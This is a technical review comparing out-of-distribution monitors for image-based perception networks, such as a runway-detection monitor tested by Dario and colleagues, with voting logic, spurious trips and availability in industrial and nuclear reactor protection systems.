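Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, derive a limit for single images in a similar way. They brightened or darkened images from a simulated car to see when its steering failed. The steering predictions still followed the road when they added 40 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, but were at the limit at 80 and useless at 120. They propose a monitor that would hand over control when an image's colour histogram overlaps too little with that of a training image.

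However, the overlap depends on the scene as well as the brightness. After the same brightness change of 40, it was 0.63 for one pair of frames and 0.37 for another. A cutoff based on one scene could be far too strict or too loose for another. Calibrating on many ordinary images would reveal this problem.

A threshold based on accuracy indicates whether the model still works, which a false alarm rate does not. The designer still has to measure separately how often the monitor will interrupt normal operation.

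### Rankings that change with the threshold

The significance level can change which detector looks best. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander controlled by reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good outcomes. They introduced nine faults, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine command or gradually changing dynamics, 166 steps into each run, leaving 334 steps for detection.

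The table shows four of the detectors. AUROC measures how well each detector separates faulty steps from normal ones. Delay is the average number of steps until the first alarm, counting runs without an alarm as 334 steps. The last column gives the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of faulty steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay | False alarms at 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
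| Prediction errors of an ensemble | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Features of recent time windows | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

The ensemble predicts the lander's next state and measures its prediction error. It ranked first of the eight detectors on AUROC but last on delay. Its scores were informative, but its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data, while most of the others used a high percentile. For the fault that altered the dynamics only when the main engine fired, it had the highest AUROC but raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

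The maximum calibration score is also an unstable threshold. It corresponds to a significance level of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores, so it gets stricter with each added score, even if the designer doesn't want it to.

The delays are also hard to compare because frequent false alarms can make a detector look fast. CUSUM was the fastest detector for the main-engine fault, but its AUROC there was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so many of its early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault began. A detector that raised an alarm at random on 1 percent of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than that of seven of the eight real detectors.

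## Voting, spurious trips and availability in protection systems

A protection system shuts down, or *trips*, a plant when a measurement such as tank pressure passes a safe limit. A sensor can miss a dangerous pressure, or it can report one that doesn't exist and cause a *spurious trip*. These errors resemble the missed shifts and false alarms of an out-of-distribution monitor. Engineers control them by installing several sensors for the same quantity and combining their readings by a vote.

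In industry standards, "2oo3" means a 2-of-3 rule, under which a system trips if at least two of its three sensors signal danger. For two sensors, 1-of-2 is the any-channel rule and 2-of-2 is the all-channel rule. Engineers often call each redundant sensor a channel, but "sensor" is clearer here because a monitor's channels usually measure different quantities.

### Formulas for the common voting rules

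The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the average probability that the system can't trip when it should. Much of it comes from failures that nobody notices, such as a pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading. Let λ be the rate of these dangerous undetected failures, and suppose technicians test the sensors at intervals of τ. At time t after the last test, the probability that a sensor has failed is about λt. This rises steadily from 0 to λτ between tests, so it averages λτ/2.

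Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, extend this to voting. A 1-of-2 system can't trip if both sensors have failed. The probability of this is (λt)², which averages to (λτ)²/3. A 2-of-2 system can't trip if either sensor has failed, so its PFD is twice that of a single sensor. A 2-of-3 system can't trip if any two sensors have failed, and each of the three possible pairs contributes (λτ)²/3.

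Let s be the rate at which one sensor gives a false signal and r the average repair time. A 1-of-2 system trips spuriously on any false signal, at a rate of 2s. A 2-of-2 system does so only if the second sensor also gives a false signal before someone repairs the first, which happens at a rate of 2s × sr. In a 2-of-3 system, any of the three sensors can give the first false signal and either of the others the second, so the rate is 3s × 2sr. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the same results for sensors that fail independently.

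| Voting rule | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λτ/2 | s |
| 1-of-2 | (λτ)²/3 | 2s |
| 2-of-2 | λτ | 2s²r |
| 2-of-3 | (λτ)² | 6s²r |
| 2-of-4 | (λτ)³ | 12s²r |

The PFD formulas in the first four rows match those in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, if we ignore repair times, failures that the system detects by itself, and failures shared by several sensors. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists the standard's full formulas.

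*PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains the 1-of-2 formula. One of the two sensors fails at a rate of 2λ and stays down for an average of τ/2, during which the other fails at a rate of λ. Both then stay down for an average of τ/3. Multiplying these terms gives 2λ × τ/2 × λ × τ/3, which is again (λτ)²/3. For 2-of-3, the standard replaces the factor 2 with 6, which gives (λτ)².

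### One failure in a million hours

Suppose each sensor has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, so λτ is 0.00876. Each sensor also gives one false signal per million hours, and repairs take eight hours. The last two columns assume that 10 percent of failures affect all the sensors at once.

| Voting rule | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, 10% shared | Years between spurious trips, 10% shared |
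|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 228 | 1 in 228 | 114 |
| 1-of-2 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 57 |
| 2-of-2 | 1 in 114 | 1 in 114 | 1,140 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,140 |
| 2-of-4 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 2,300 | 1,140 |

A large plant has many protection functions, so even one spurious trip per function every 57 years adds up. With a hundred functions, 1-of-2 voting would cause a spurious trip about every seven months, while 2-of-3 voting would cause one about every 11 years.

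The 2-of-3 rule is a common compromise because it is the smallest system that withstands either one dangerous failure or one false signal. A k-of-n system can still trip after n − k sensors have failed dangerously, and it doesn't trip on k − 1 false signals. To withstand one false signal, k must be at least 2, and withstanding one dangerous failure then requires a third sensor. In the example, 2-of-3 is almost as likely to trip on demand as 1-of-2 when some failures are shared, and it has one twentieth as many spurious trips.

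### Common-cause failures

The 10 percent in the table is the *beta factor*, β, the share of a sensor's failures that also affect all the other sensors at once. For example, one technician might miscalibrate all three the same way. Shared failures add βλτ/2 to the PFD under any voting rule that can tolerate a dangerous failure.

The shared-failure term quickly dominates the PFD. In the 2-of-3 example, which Lundteigen and Rausand also use, it accounts for about seven eighths of the total. Shared failures also limit how much extra sensors can help. With a beta factor of 10 percent, even a hundred sensors would have at least a tenth of a single sensor's PFD. Going from 2-of-3 to 2-of-4 would reduce the PFD by a factor of 114 if failures were independent, but with shared failures the reduction is only 12 percent.

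The standard beta model is crude because it assumes that a shared event affects either one sensor or all of them. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* compares it with the PDS method from the Norwegian offshore industry, which multiplies the shared part of the spurious trip rate by 2.0 for 2-of-3 and 2.8 for 2-of-4. In the example, that would shorten the time between spurious trips from 1,140 years to about 570 and 410 years. Sources also disagree slightly about the spurious trip rate for 1-of-2. Ye gives the rate as 2s, whereas Lundteigen and Rausand use (2 − β)s, since a shared failure that triggers both sensors causes only one trip.

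The beta factor for spurious trips can also differ from the one for failures on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck valve actuator, which can stop the valve from closing in an emergency but can't make it close too early. Similarly, the beta factor for a monitor's false alarms can differ from the one for its misses.

### Four sets of sensors in a reactor

*Reactor Protection System (2008)*, a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a system for reactors designed by Combustion Engineering. It can trip the reactor for any of ten reasons, such as excessive power, low coolant flow or high pressure in the containment building. Four separate sets of sensors monitor these conditions, and a trip needs signals from at least two of the four.

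The manual explains this choice by comparing it with smaller systems. A single sensor might fail without anyone noticing. A 1-of-2 system solves that problem, but one false signal shuts down the reactor, and testing one sensor leaves only the other in service. A 2-of-3 system still works correctly if one sensor fails silently or gives a false signal. However, technicians test a sensor by putting it in the tripped state, which leaves the other two as a 1-of-2 system that a single false signal would trip. With four sensors, technicians can bypass one and still have a complete 2-of-3 system.

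Bypassing has its own risks. The design would let someone bypass the same function in several sets, so the plant makes only one key available for each function. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect of bypassing in a 1-of-2 system whose repairs take a month. Keeping the plant running with both sensors disconnected during repairs adds 0.0015 to the PFD, nearly 60 times the contribution from undetected failures. Leaving the working sensor connected avoids almost all of this increase.

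The two signals must also concern the same condition. In an example from the NRC manual, a steam generator slowly loses pressure into the containment building. Set A detects high pressure in the building, and then set C detects low pressure in the steam generator. Two of the four sets have now signalled danger, but about different conditions, so the reactor keeps running. It trips when set D also detects low pressure in the steam generator.

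Reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox use "global" logic, in which two signals can trip the reactor even if they concern different conditions. In the example, the reactor would trip earlier, at the second signal. But two unrelated faults can also trip it. With ten conditions and the same fault rate for every sensor, pairs of independent faults would cause spurious trips ten times as often under global logic as when both signals must concern the same condition.

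### When a spurious trip is itself a risk

In 1989, the owners of the Babcock & Wilcox reactors disagreed with the NRC over what to do with a failed set of sensors. Bypassing the set leaves a 2-of-3 system, while putting it in the tripped state leaves a 1-of-3 system, because one more signal is then enough to trip the reactor. The NRC required operators to trip a failed set if they couldn't repair it within 48 hours. *Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals* (Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson, 1989) argues on the owners' behalf that bypassing the set with no time limit is safer.

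They used operating records and a risk model to compare the two policies. These are their estimates for reactors of the Davis-Besse type:

| | Failed set bypassed (2-of-3) | Failed set tripped (1-of-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 million demands | 3 | 0.9 |
| Spurious trips per reactor-year | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Core melts per 100 million reactor-years from failures to trip | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Core melts per 100 million reactor-years from spurious trips | 10.7 | 27.0 |

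The 1-of-3 system is more likely to trip when it should. But each spurious trip disturbs the reactor and carries a small risk of core melt, estimated in the model at 3.7 per ten million trips. The added risk from spurious trips is nearly 40 times the risk avoided through better detection.

About half of the extra spurious trips come from single false signals. Four of the reactors had recorded five such signals in roughly five and a half years, and each would have shut down its reactor if another set had already been tripped. The rest come from human error, because technicians would have to reset the failed set and trip it again for every weekly test of the circuit breakers.

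The owners had an interest in this result because they wanted to avoid shutdowns. The risk per spurious trip came from a model of one plant, Oconee, and the figure for trips caused by human error is an extrapolation. Still, the conclusion for Davis-Besse would reverse only if the model overstated the risk of a spurious trip by a factor of about 40. For Oconee, both policies had the same estimated failure rate on demand, one in a million, because most of it came from breaker failures, which voting on the sensors did not affect.

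### Where the comparison with monitors fails

Voting makes sense because redundant sensors measure the same quantity. If three gauges on a tank read 150 bar and the fourth reads 90, the fourth is probably broken, and voting rightly excludes its reading.

The landing monitor's channels measure different quantities. If saturation alarms while brightness, entropy and edge content look normal, the camera may have lost its colour. A 2-of-4 vote would discard that lone alarm, even though no other channel can detect the fault. This is why 2-of-4 detected only about a third as many one-channel shifts as the any-channel rule in the four-channel example.

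The Combustion Engineering system also lets any one of its ten conditions trip the reactor alone. It votes only among the four sensors for each condition, so it is an any-channel rule whose ten channels each contain a 2-of-4 vote. This reactor design is therefore not a precedent for requiring brightness and saturation to agree.

Even when all the channels react to the same shift, 2-of-3 voting works less well in a monitor than in a protection system because the channels make errors much more often. If each of three independent sensors in a protection system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of either kind of error, 2-of-3 voting reduces both to about 3 in a million. If three independent monitor channels have thresholds at which each misses 40 percent of foggy images and raises false alarms on 5 percent of clear ones, 2-of-3 voting lowers the false alarm rate to 0.7 percent but still misses 35 percent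 of the foggy images.

The PFD formulas don't carry over at all. They describe parts that work at first, break at a known average rate and stay broken until the next test. A channel that can't detect thin smoke hasn't broken, so it would pass every hardware test, and testing it more often wouldn't reduce how long it misses thin smoke.

### What does carry over

Voting can help a monitor if it has independent measurements of the same quantity. Computing brightness three times from one image is useless because the results will always match, but a monitor could take a vote among three cameras on brightness and a separate vote on saturation. An alarm on either quantity would be enough to reject the input. This design reduces false alarms from faulty cameras without requiring a shift to affect several quantities.

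A broken pressure gauge leaves the reactor itself unharmed, whereas a broken camera gives the network bad images. If two cameras outvote the third, the system must therefore also stop the network from using the third camera's images. Comparing the cameras helps find the fault, just as reactor operators periodically compare the four readings of each quantity to find faulty gauges.

As in protection systems, common causes limit the benefit of redundancy, here through shared blind spots, although a beta factor for hardware can't predict this limit. US reactor rules require protection systems to be separate from control systems, so that a control failure can't disable the protection. A monitor that uses the network's own hidden layers lacks this separation.

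A reactor's trip circuits need electricity to keep it running, so a complete power failure trips the reactor. Similarly, a monitor should treat a missing or late score as an alarm. Otherwise a crashed channel looks the same as one that has detected nothing unusual.

The maintenance advantage of 2-of-4 voting applies to out-of-distribution monitors only when their channels are redundant. Bypassing one pressure sensor leaves three others that measure the same pressure. If engineers switch off the landing monitor's only saturation channel to recalibrate it, the monitor may be unable to detect a loss of colour until they finish.

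### From false alarms to lost time

Spurious trips are rare enough that engineers count them per year. The monitor with 10 inputs a second and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent raises 36 false alarms per hour of operation, or one every 100 seconds on average. If each alarm takes the system out of use for 10 seconds, the system is unavailable for an average of 10 seconds in every 110, or about 9 percent of the time.

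In general, with A false alarms per hour of operation and a recovery time of R hours, the share of time lost is

AR/(1 + AR).

| False alarms per hour of operation | 1 second to recover | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| 3.6 | 0.1% | 1% | 23% |
| 0.36 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

Downtime depends on the product of A and R, so halving the recovery time reduces it as much as halving the number of false alarms. Shortening recovery may be the better choice, because using stricter thresholds to reduce false alarms would also reduce power. If a person has to inspect the scene before every restart, recovery may take minutes, and even a few false alarms an hour cause substantial downtime.

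The 9 percent figure applies if the alarms come one at a time. If they come in clusters of ten successive frames, one recovery can cover a whole cluster, and the loss falls to about 1 percent. Real shifts add to this loss. A monitor that correctly rejects every image during an hour of fog makes the function unavailable for the whole hour.

### When stopping is dangerous

IEC 61508 classifies spurious activation as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the plant in a safe state. Similarly, a warehouse robot can usually stop and wait. In such systems, a false alarm mainly causes delay, so an any-channel rule may be acceptable even if it alarms fairly often.

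Other systems have no harmless response. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that deploys during normal driving. They also list risks from ordinary shutdowns, such as mechanical stress and hazards during the restart.

An aircraft on final approach can't stop. If the monitor rejects the camera images, the aircraft must either abandon the landing and climb away or continue with another way of checking the pad. Climbing away is a standard manoeuvre, but it uses energy and only postpones the landing. At 36 false alarms an hour, if frames were independent, about 26 percent of 30-second landings would contain at least one. An air taxi with enough battery for two attempts would then lose both to false alarms about 7 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher if the same pad causes false alarms on both approaches.

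The designer has to include this danger in the harm a false alarm can do, which makes the best threshold stricter. That harm may also change during the landing, because breaking off at 100 metres is easier than just above the ground. The monitor could therefore be sensitive early in the approach and require stronger evidence near the end.

Reactor protection systems already change their rules with the operating conditions. The trip for a rapid rise in power during start-up is active only between 0.0001 and 15 percent of full power, because the measurements are too unreliable below that range and other protection takes over above it. A landing monitor whose thresholds vary by phase would likewise need other protection in the last phase, such as a second sensor that can detect people.

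Hodge and colleagues add that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. In their example, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings enters one with black ceilings. The new images are out-of-distribution, so an alarm would be correct by the usual definition, but stopping the robot would gain nothing because the ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. In systems where stopping is itself dangerous, each such alarm adds risk.

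### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust, and that operators may then bypass the protection temporarily or permanently. Lundteigen and Rausand also mention a loss of confidence, and Hodge and colleagues expect too many false alarms from a monitor to cause "operator distrust". None of them supports this with measurements of how people behaved. The claim is plausible, but a designer can't tell from it whether operators will tolerate one false alarm a day or one an hour.

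The possible damage from a bypass is easier to estimate. The 2-of-3 system in the example has a PFD of 0.0005, including shared failures. If annoyed operators bypass it for one day a year, that adds 1/365, or 0.0027, to the PFD, which is more than five times the original figure. Adding a fourth sensor would reduce the PFD by only 0.00006, so preventing that day of bypass would improve safety far more.

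The reactor owners did have figures on mistakes people make while working on a protection system. With monthly tests of the sensors, errors during testing caused about 0.5 spurious trips per reactor-year. Enzinna and colleagues predicted that testing every six months would reduce this to 0.29, assuming that errors are proportional to how often people operate the controls. These figures support another of Ye's concerns, that investigating false trips and restarting the plant give people more opportunities to make mistakes, but they don't measure distrust.

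Hodge and colleagues recommend that formal requirements for monitors of learned models set a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". In their October 2025 review, they also recommend planning how to respond to each kind of alert, including the immediate action, an assessment of its effects and steps to fix the cause. The immediate action may be to call an operator or switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance.

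### Graded responses

A system can have responses between ignoring an alarm and stopping. It could slow down or warn someone when one channel alarms, and hand over control when two do. The table shows how this would work with four independent channels, with thresholds set to give the any-channel rule an overall false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Input | At least one alarm: slow down | At least two alarms: hand over |
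|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 0.1% |
| One channel shifted by 3 standard deviations | 79% | 3% |
| Four channels shifted by 1.5 | 65% | 23% |

The main argument for this design is that it keeps the any-channel rule's power to detect shifts while reducing the disruption from most false alarms. Only about one ordinary input in a thousand causes a handover. Slowing down also gives the vehicle more time to collect images that may show whether the first alarm was false.

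The main objection is that when a shift affects only one channel (second row), the system usually slows down but almost never hands over, however clear that channel's evidence is. If a camera loses its colour, the vehicle may continue at reduced speed indefinitely with a network that can no longer recognise people. The 2-of-4 rule has the same weakness, because this system also counts alarms before handing over.

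A second, higher threshold can reduce this problem. If the system also hands over when any single score exceeds 3.5, it hands over on about 33 percent of inputs in the second row instead of 3 percent, while false handovers rise only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. It could also hand over when one channel keeps raising alarms for several seconds.

The NRC manual describes a graded response of this kind, based on the size of the reading. If reactor power is at 20 percent, the trip limit is 30 percent and a warning sounds at 26. Warnings from two of the four sensors also prevent anyone from withdrawing the control rods further, which would raise the power. This response causes little disruption because it blocks only the dangerous action and lets the reactor keep running. For a landing system, the equivalent might be to stop the descent and hover while the monitor checks more images.

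Warnings can become routine, however. During a normal power increase from 20 to 100 percent, the warning sounds about eight times, once every ten percentage points, and operators press buttons each time to raise the limit. The manual doesn't report any harm from this, but a warning that people regularly clear during normal work may be less effective in an emergency.

Each intermediate response also needs its own safety argument. Slowing down is sensible for a robot in an empty warehouse but can be dangerous for a car in fast traffic, and hovering drains an air taxi's battery. Designers have to test more combinations of states, including cases where alarms repeatedly appear and disappear.

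Hodge and colleagues suggest that the response could also depend on why an input is unusual, since a blurred road sign may need different handling from a clear sign that the network has never seen. One system they review, AESOP, first compares a robot's situation with its earlier experience and then uses a large language model to help select a fallback. This could suit unfamiliar situations better than a fixed rule, but the slower second step has to finish in time. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report their methods' running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

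## A runway-detection monitor tested for safety and availability

Dario and colleagues tested a monitor for a network that finds the runway in landing images. The monitor includes an any-channel rule over brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content. They counted how many wrong and right outputs the monitor removes. These counts matter because interrupting a landing is worthwhile only if the rejected outputs would often have been wrong. A false alarm rate doesn't measure this, because it counts rejected in-distribution inputs whether or not the model handled them well.

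### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

They used three measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplest version, every output is either right or wrong, and each measure is a share of all inputs:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts.
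- *Availability cost* is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects.

Suppose a network is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and a monitor rejects 10 of the images, including 4 that the network got wrong. The safety gain is 0.04, the residual hazard is 0.16 and the availability cost is 0.06. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, here 0.20. The monitor catches 4 of the 20 errors, so its power against errors is 20 percent. It also rejects 6 of the 80 correct outputs, so its false alarm rate is 7.5 percent.

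The general definitions cover everything that happens after an output. Safety gain is the average improvement in safety from adding the monitor, residual hazard is how far safety still falls short of what a perfect model would achieve, and availability cost is the average loss of progress on the mission. Designers can rarely calculate these exactly, and how they simplify them can change how a monitor is judged.

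Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Its monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare. Measured frame by frame, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. But it prevented just half of the accidents and cut availability, measured in driving time, by 80 percent. The simulated car never restarted after an emergency stop, so one wrongly rejected frame eliminated all the driving time that would have followed.

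They also tested a drone that has to choose an emergency landing area. The monitor removed 80.5 percent of the hazard when they scored each candidate area separately, but only about a third when they scored the area the drone finally chose, because rejecting a safe area can leave the drone with worse options. Dario and colleagues score single images, so they can't detect effects like this.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

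A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that researchers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch. They call the inputs a model handles correctly its *model scope*, and all other inputs *out-of-model-scope*.

One of their reasons is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened small photographs in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent. It isn't obvious whether the first step already makes the photographs out-of-distribution. It is much clearer whether an output is wrong, at least for labelled test images.

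Their main experiment simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which is easy in a laboratory because the researchers know which dataset each image came from. They used 27 out-of-distribution datasets and two networks. When the out-of-distribution images showed new kinds of object, the network was bound to be wrong about all of them, and the detector caught every one. In most of these cases it still missed more than 7 percent of all errors, because the network also made mistakes on in-distribution images. The detector did worse when the out-of-distribution images were distorted or deliberately manipulated, and it also rejected many correct outputs.

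The share of errors that such a detector misses depends on how common shifts are. Suppose a network is wrong on 20 percent of ordinary images, and 1 percent of all images are shifted so badly that it always fails on them. A detector that flags every shifted image and no others would catch only about 5 percent of the network's errors.

Dario and colleagues defend rejecting unfamiliar images even when the network happens to be right. The best argument for this is that a few correct outputs in fog don't establish that the network will cope with the next fog bank. Aviation guidance also supports this. Torens and colleagues quote a European Union Aviation Safety Agency objective that designers should be able to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they guarantee the model's performance. That guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the distribution, even when the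 model's output is correct.

This defence is convincing for dense fog or a failing camera, but much weaker if the monitor rejects a clear image only because the airport is slightly brighter than those in the training set. The designers want the network to work on such images, so error counts are the better test for them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a nearly opposite objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They think popular detectors are badly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, whereas Guérin and colleagues think detecting them is the wrong goal. Popular detectors check whether a trained classifier is uncertain, or whether its hidden features lie far from those seen in training. Neither is the same as checking whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier that has only learned to tell trucks from cars may confidently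 call a dog a truck, because its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles.

Researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score distinguished the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. With larger networks, they gave a simple classifier the hidden features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector never has. On difficult datasets even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups, so adding more scores computed from the same features wouldn't fully separate them either.

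The objection doesn't apply directly to brightness or edge content, which a monitor computes from the image without using the network. Dario and colleagues also avoid part of it by reserving "out-of-distribution" for monitors that look only at the input, and judging monitors that use hidden features or outputs by the model's errors.

### Three monitors in series

Dario and colleagues published their experiment at a pattern recognition conference in August 2026. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector, on synthetic landing images made with Google Earth Studio. Of the 12,212 available images, they kept the 64 percent that showed the runway from a position and angle within the intended operating conditions. This left 6,410 training images from 22 runways and 1,458 validation images from five others.

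Each new image goes through three monitors:

1. The *operating-conditions monitor* uses the aircraft's position and attitude. It rejects the image if any of six numbers is out of range. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees.
2. The *OOD monitor* computes brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content. It rejects the image if any of the four falls in a thin tail of the training distribution.
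3. The *model-behaviour monitor* looks at values from the last layer before the network's output. During training, it groups the values that came with correct detections and draws a box around each group. It then treats a new detection as suspect if its values fall outside the boxes.

The system uses the network's output only if all three monitors accept the image, so it follows an any-channel rule. The operating-conditions and OOD monitors also use any-channel rules internally.

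The OOD monitor takes its four image properties and its fitted beta curves from Torens and colleagues. They mention the any-channel rule, which rejects an image when a single property is unusual, but only as "one example" of how to combine the four. They used the Mahalanobis distance for their own joint decision, so their work is not evidence that the any-channel rule is the best way to combine the properties.

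Torens and colleagues don't state the level at which they cut off the tails, and Dario and colleagues write only "e.g., 1%". If the cutoff was 1 percent in each of the two tails, the four channels together could reject at most 8 percent of images from the fitted distributions, whether or not the channels are independent. But the monitor rejected 19.1 percent of the uncorrupted test images. Unusual flight positions don't explain the difference, because the monitor also rejected 18 percent of the images that had passed the operating-conditions monitor.

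The level may have been looser than 1 percent, or the beta curves may have fitted badly. Another likely cause is that none of the 79 runways in the test images appear in the training set. Many images of one runway share the same grass, soil and buildings, so 6,410 images from 22 runways cover much less of the variation in brightness and colour than 6,410 unrelated images would. The actual false alarm rate can then be far above the nominal one.

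### Results on ordinary images

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images without added corruption. Dario and colleagues counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. A predicted outline counted as accurate if the area it shared with the true outline was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together.

By this standard the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of images. That doesn't quite agree with their report that it found 78.1 percent of the runways, because with one runway in each image it should have failed on at least 21.9 percent. The difference is small and probably doesn't affect the comparison between monitors.

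The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures; Dario and colleagues do not report them. The share rejected is the safety gain plus the availability cost.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% |
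| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% |
| Model behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% |
| Operating conditions and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 21% |
| Operating conditions and model behaviour | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard by about half, from 0.202 to 0.105. They also rejected 39 percent of the network's correct outputs, and these rejections amounted to 31.1 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

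On ordinary images, the OOD monitor's extra rejections did no better than random ones. Adding it to the other two monitors raised the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, which means it rejected a further 13.1 percent of images. About 17.6 percent of these were errors, which is about the same error rate as among the 72.3 percent of images that the other two monitors had accepted.

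A monitor that rejected 19.1 percent of images at random would have added about 0.024 to the safety gain and 0.114 to the availability cost, almost the same as the OOD monitor.

The 13.1 percent is about 290 images, of which about 51 were errors, so chance could have moved the share of errors by several points. The estimate is even less certain because images of the same runway resemble each other. But the share would have to more than double to match the model-behaviour monitor's 38 percent.

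That monitor did much better than chance. It removed almost as many errors as the OOD monitor and reduced availability less than half as much. This makes sense because it checks the network's response to the image, which can be normal even when the field is unusually bright.

Using the network's own features doesn't guarantee such a result, however. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind on small photographs, some with altered brightness. By the same calculation, the network was wrong on about 32 percent of the images the monitor rejected, the same share as among all the images.

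The OOD monitor's extra rejections removed one error for every 4.7 correct outputs lost, and the remaining images contain errors in the same proportion. If the danger of a wrong runway position justifies that trade-off, it also justifies rejecting all the remaining images and no longer using the network.

Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This small overlap alone doesn't show that each monitor targets a different kind of error. Three monitors that caught errors at random, independently and at the measured rates, would have a combined safety gain of 0.102, slightly more than the measured 0.097.

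The operating-conditions monitor did only slightly better than chance here. Errors made up 22 percent of its rejections, compared with 20 percent of all images. Torens and colleagues had much better results when they excluded drone images taken outside the intended altitude, speed and camera angle. The share of their network's detections that were correct rose from 74 to 96 percent, and the share of people it found rose from 51 to 87 percent. But the excluded flights were extreme. Some had the camera tilted by 45 degrees, and one took place at 80 metres when the limit was 50. They also don't report how many labelled images remained, so the loss of availability is unknown.

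### Results on corrupted images

An OOD monitor should be most useful when something goes wrong with the image. Dario and colleagues corrupted the same 2,212 images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. These corruptions didn't change the position and attitude data, so the operating-conditions monitor couldn't detect them.

The table shows the OOD monitor alone in some of these conditions. The last two columns are again arithmetic.

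| Images | Error rate of the network | Safety gain | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 0.041 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 0.089 | 0.311 | 40.0% | 22% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 0.281 | 0.666 | 94.7% | 30% |
| Mild defocus blur | 24.6% | 0.073 | 0.267 | 34.0% | 21% |
| Moderate defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.421 | 0.579 | 100% | 42% |
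| Moderate frosted blur | 38.6% | 0.060 | 0.134 | 19.4% | 31% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 0.319 | 0.679 | 99.8% | 32% |

With mild Gaussian noise, the monitor removed practically all of the hazard by rejecting practically every image, even though the network was still correct on about two thirds of them. The monitor's rejection rate rose from 19.1 to 99.8 percent, so it is excellent at detecting noise. But the safety gain of 0.319 doesn't show that it can recognise errors, because switching the network off would have achieved the same gain.

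Under moderate frosted blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled, yet the monitor rejected 19.4 percent of the images, almost the same share as without corruption. It therefore had no measurable ability to detect this shift. Frosted blur scrambles neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing them, so it may leave enough abrupt changes in grey value for the edge channel to give normal readings. Dario and colleagues don't report the four channels separately, so this is only a guess.

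In each of these conditions, errors were at most slightly more common among the rejected images than among all images, and with moderate frosted blur they were less common. The four image properties can show that a picture is degraded, but they are a poor guide to whether the network will fail on it. This is to be expected, since the monitor uses no information from the network.

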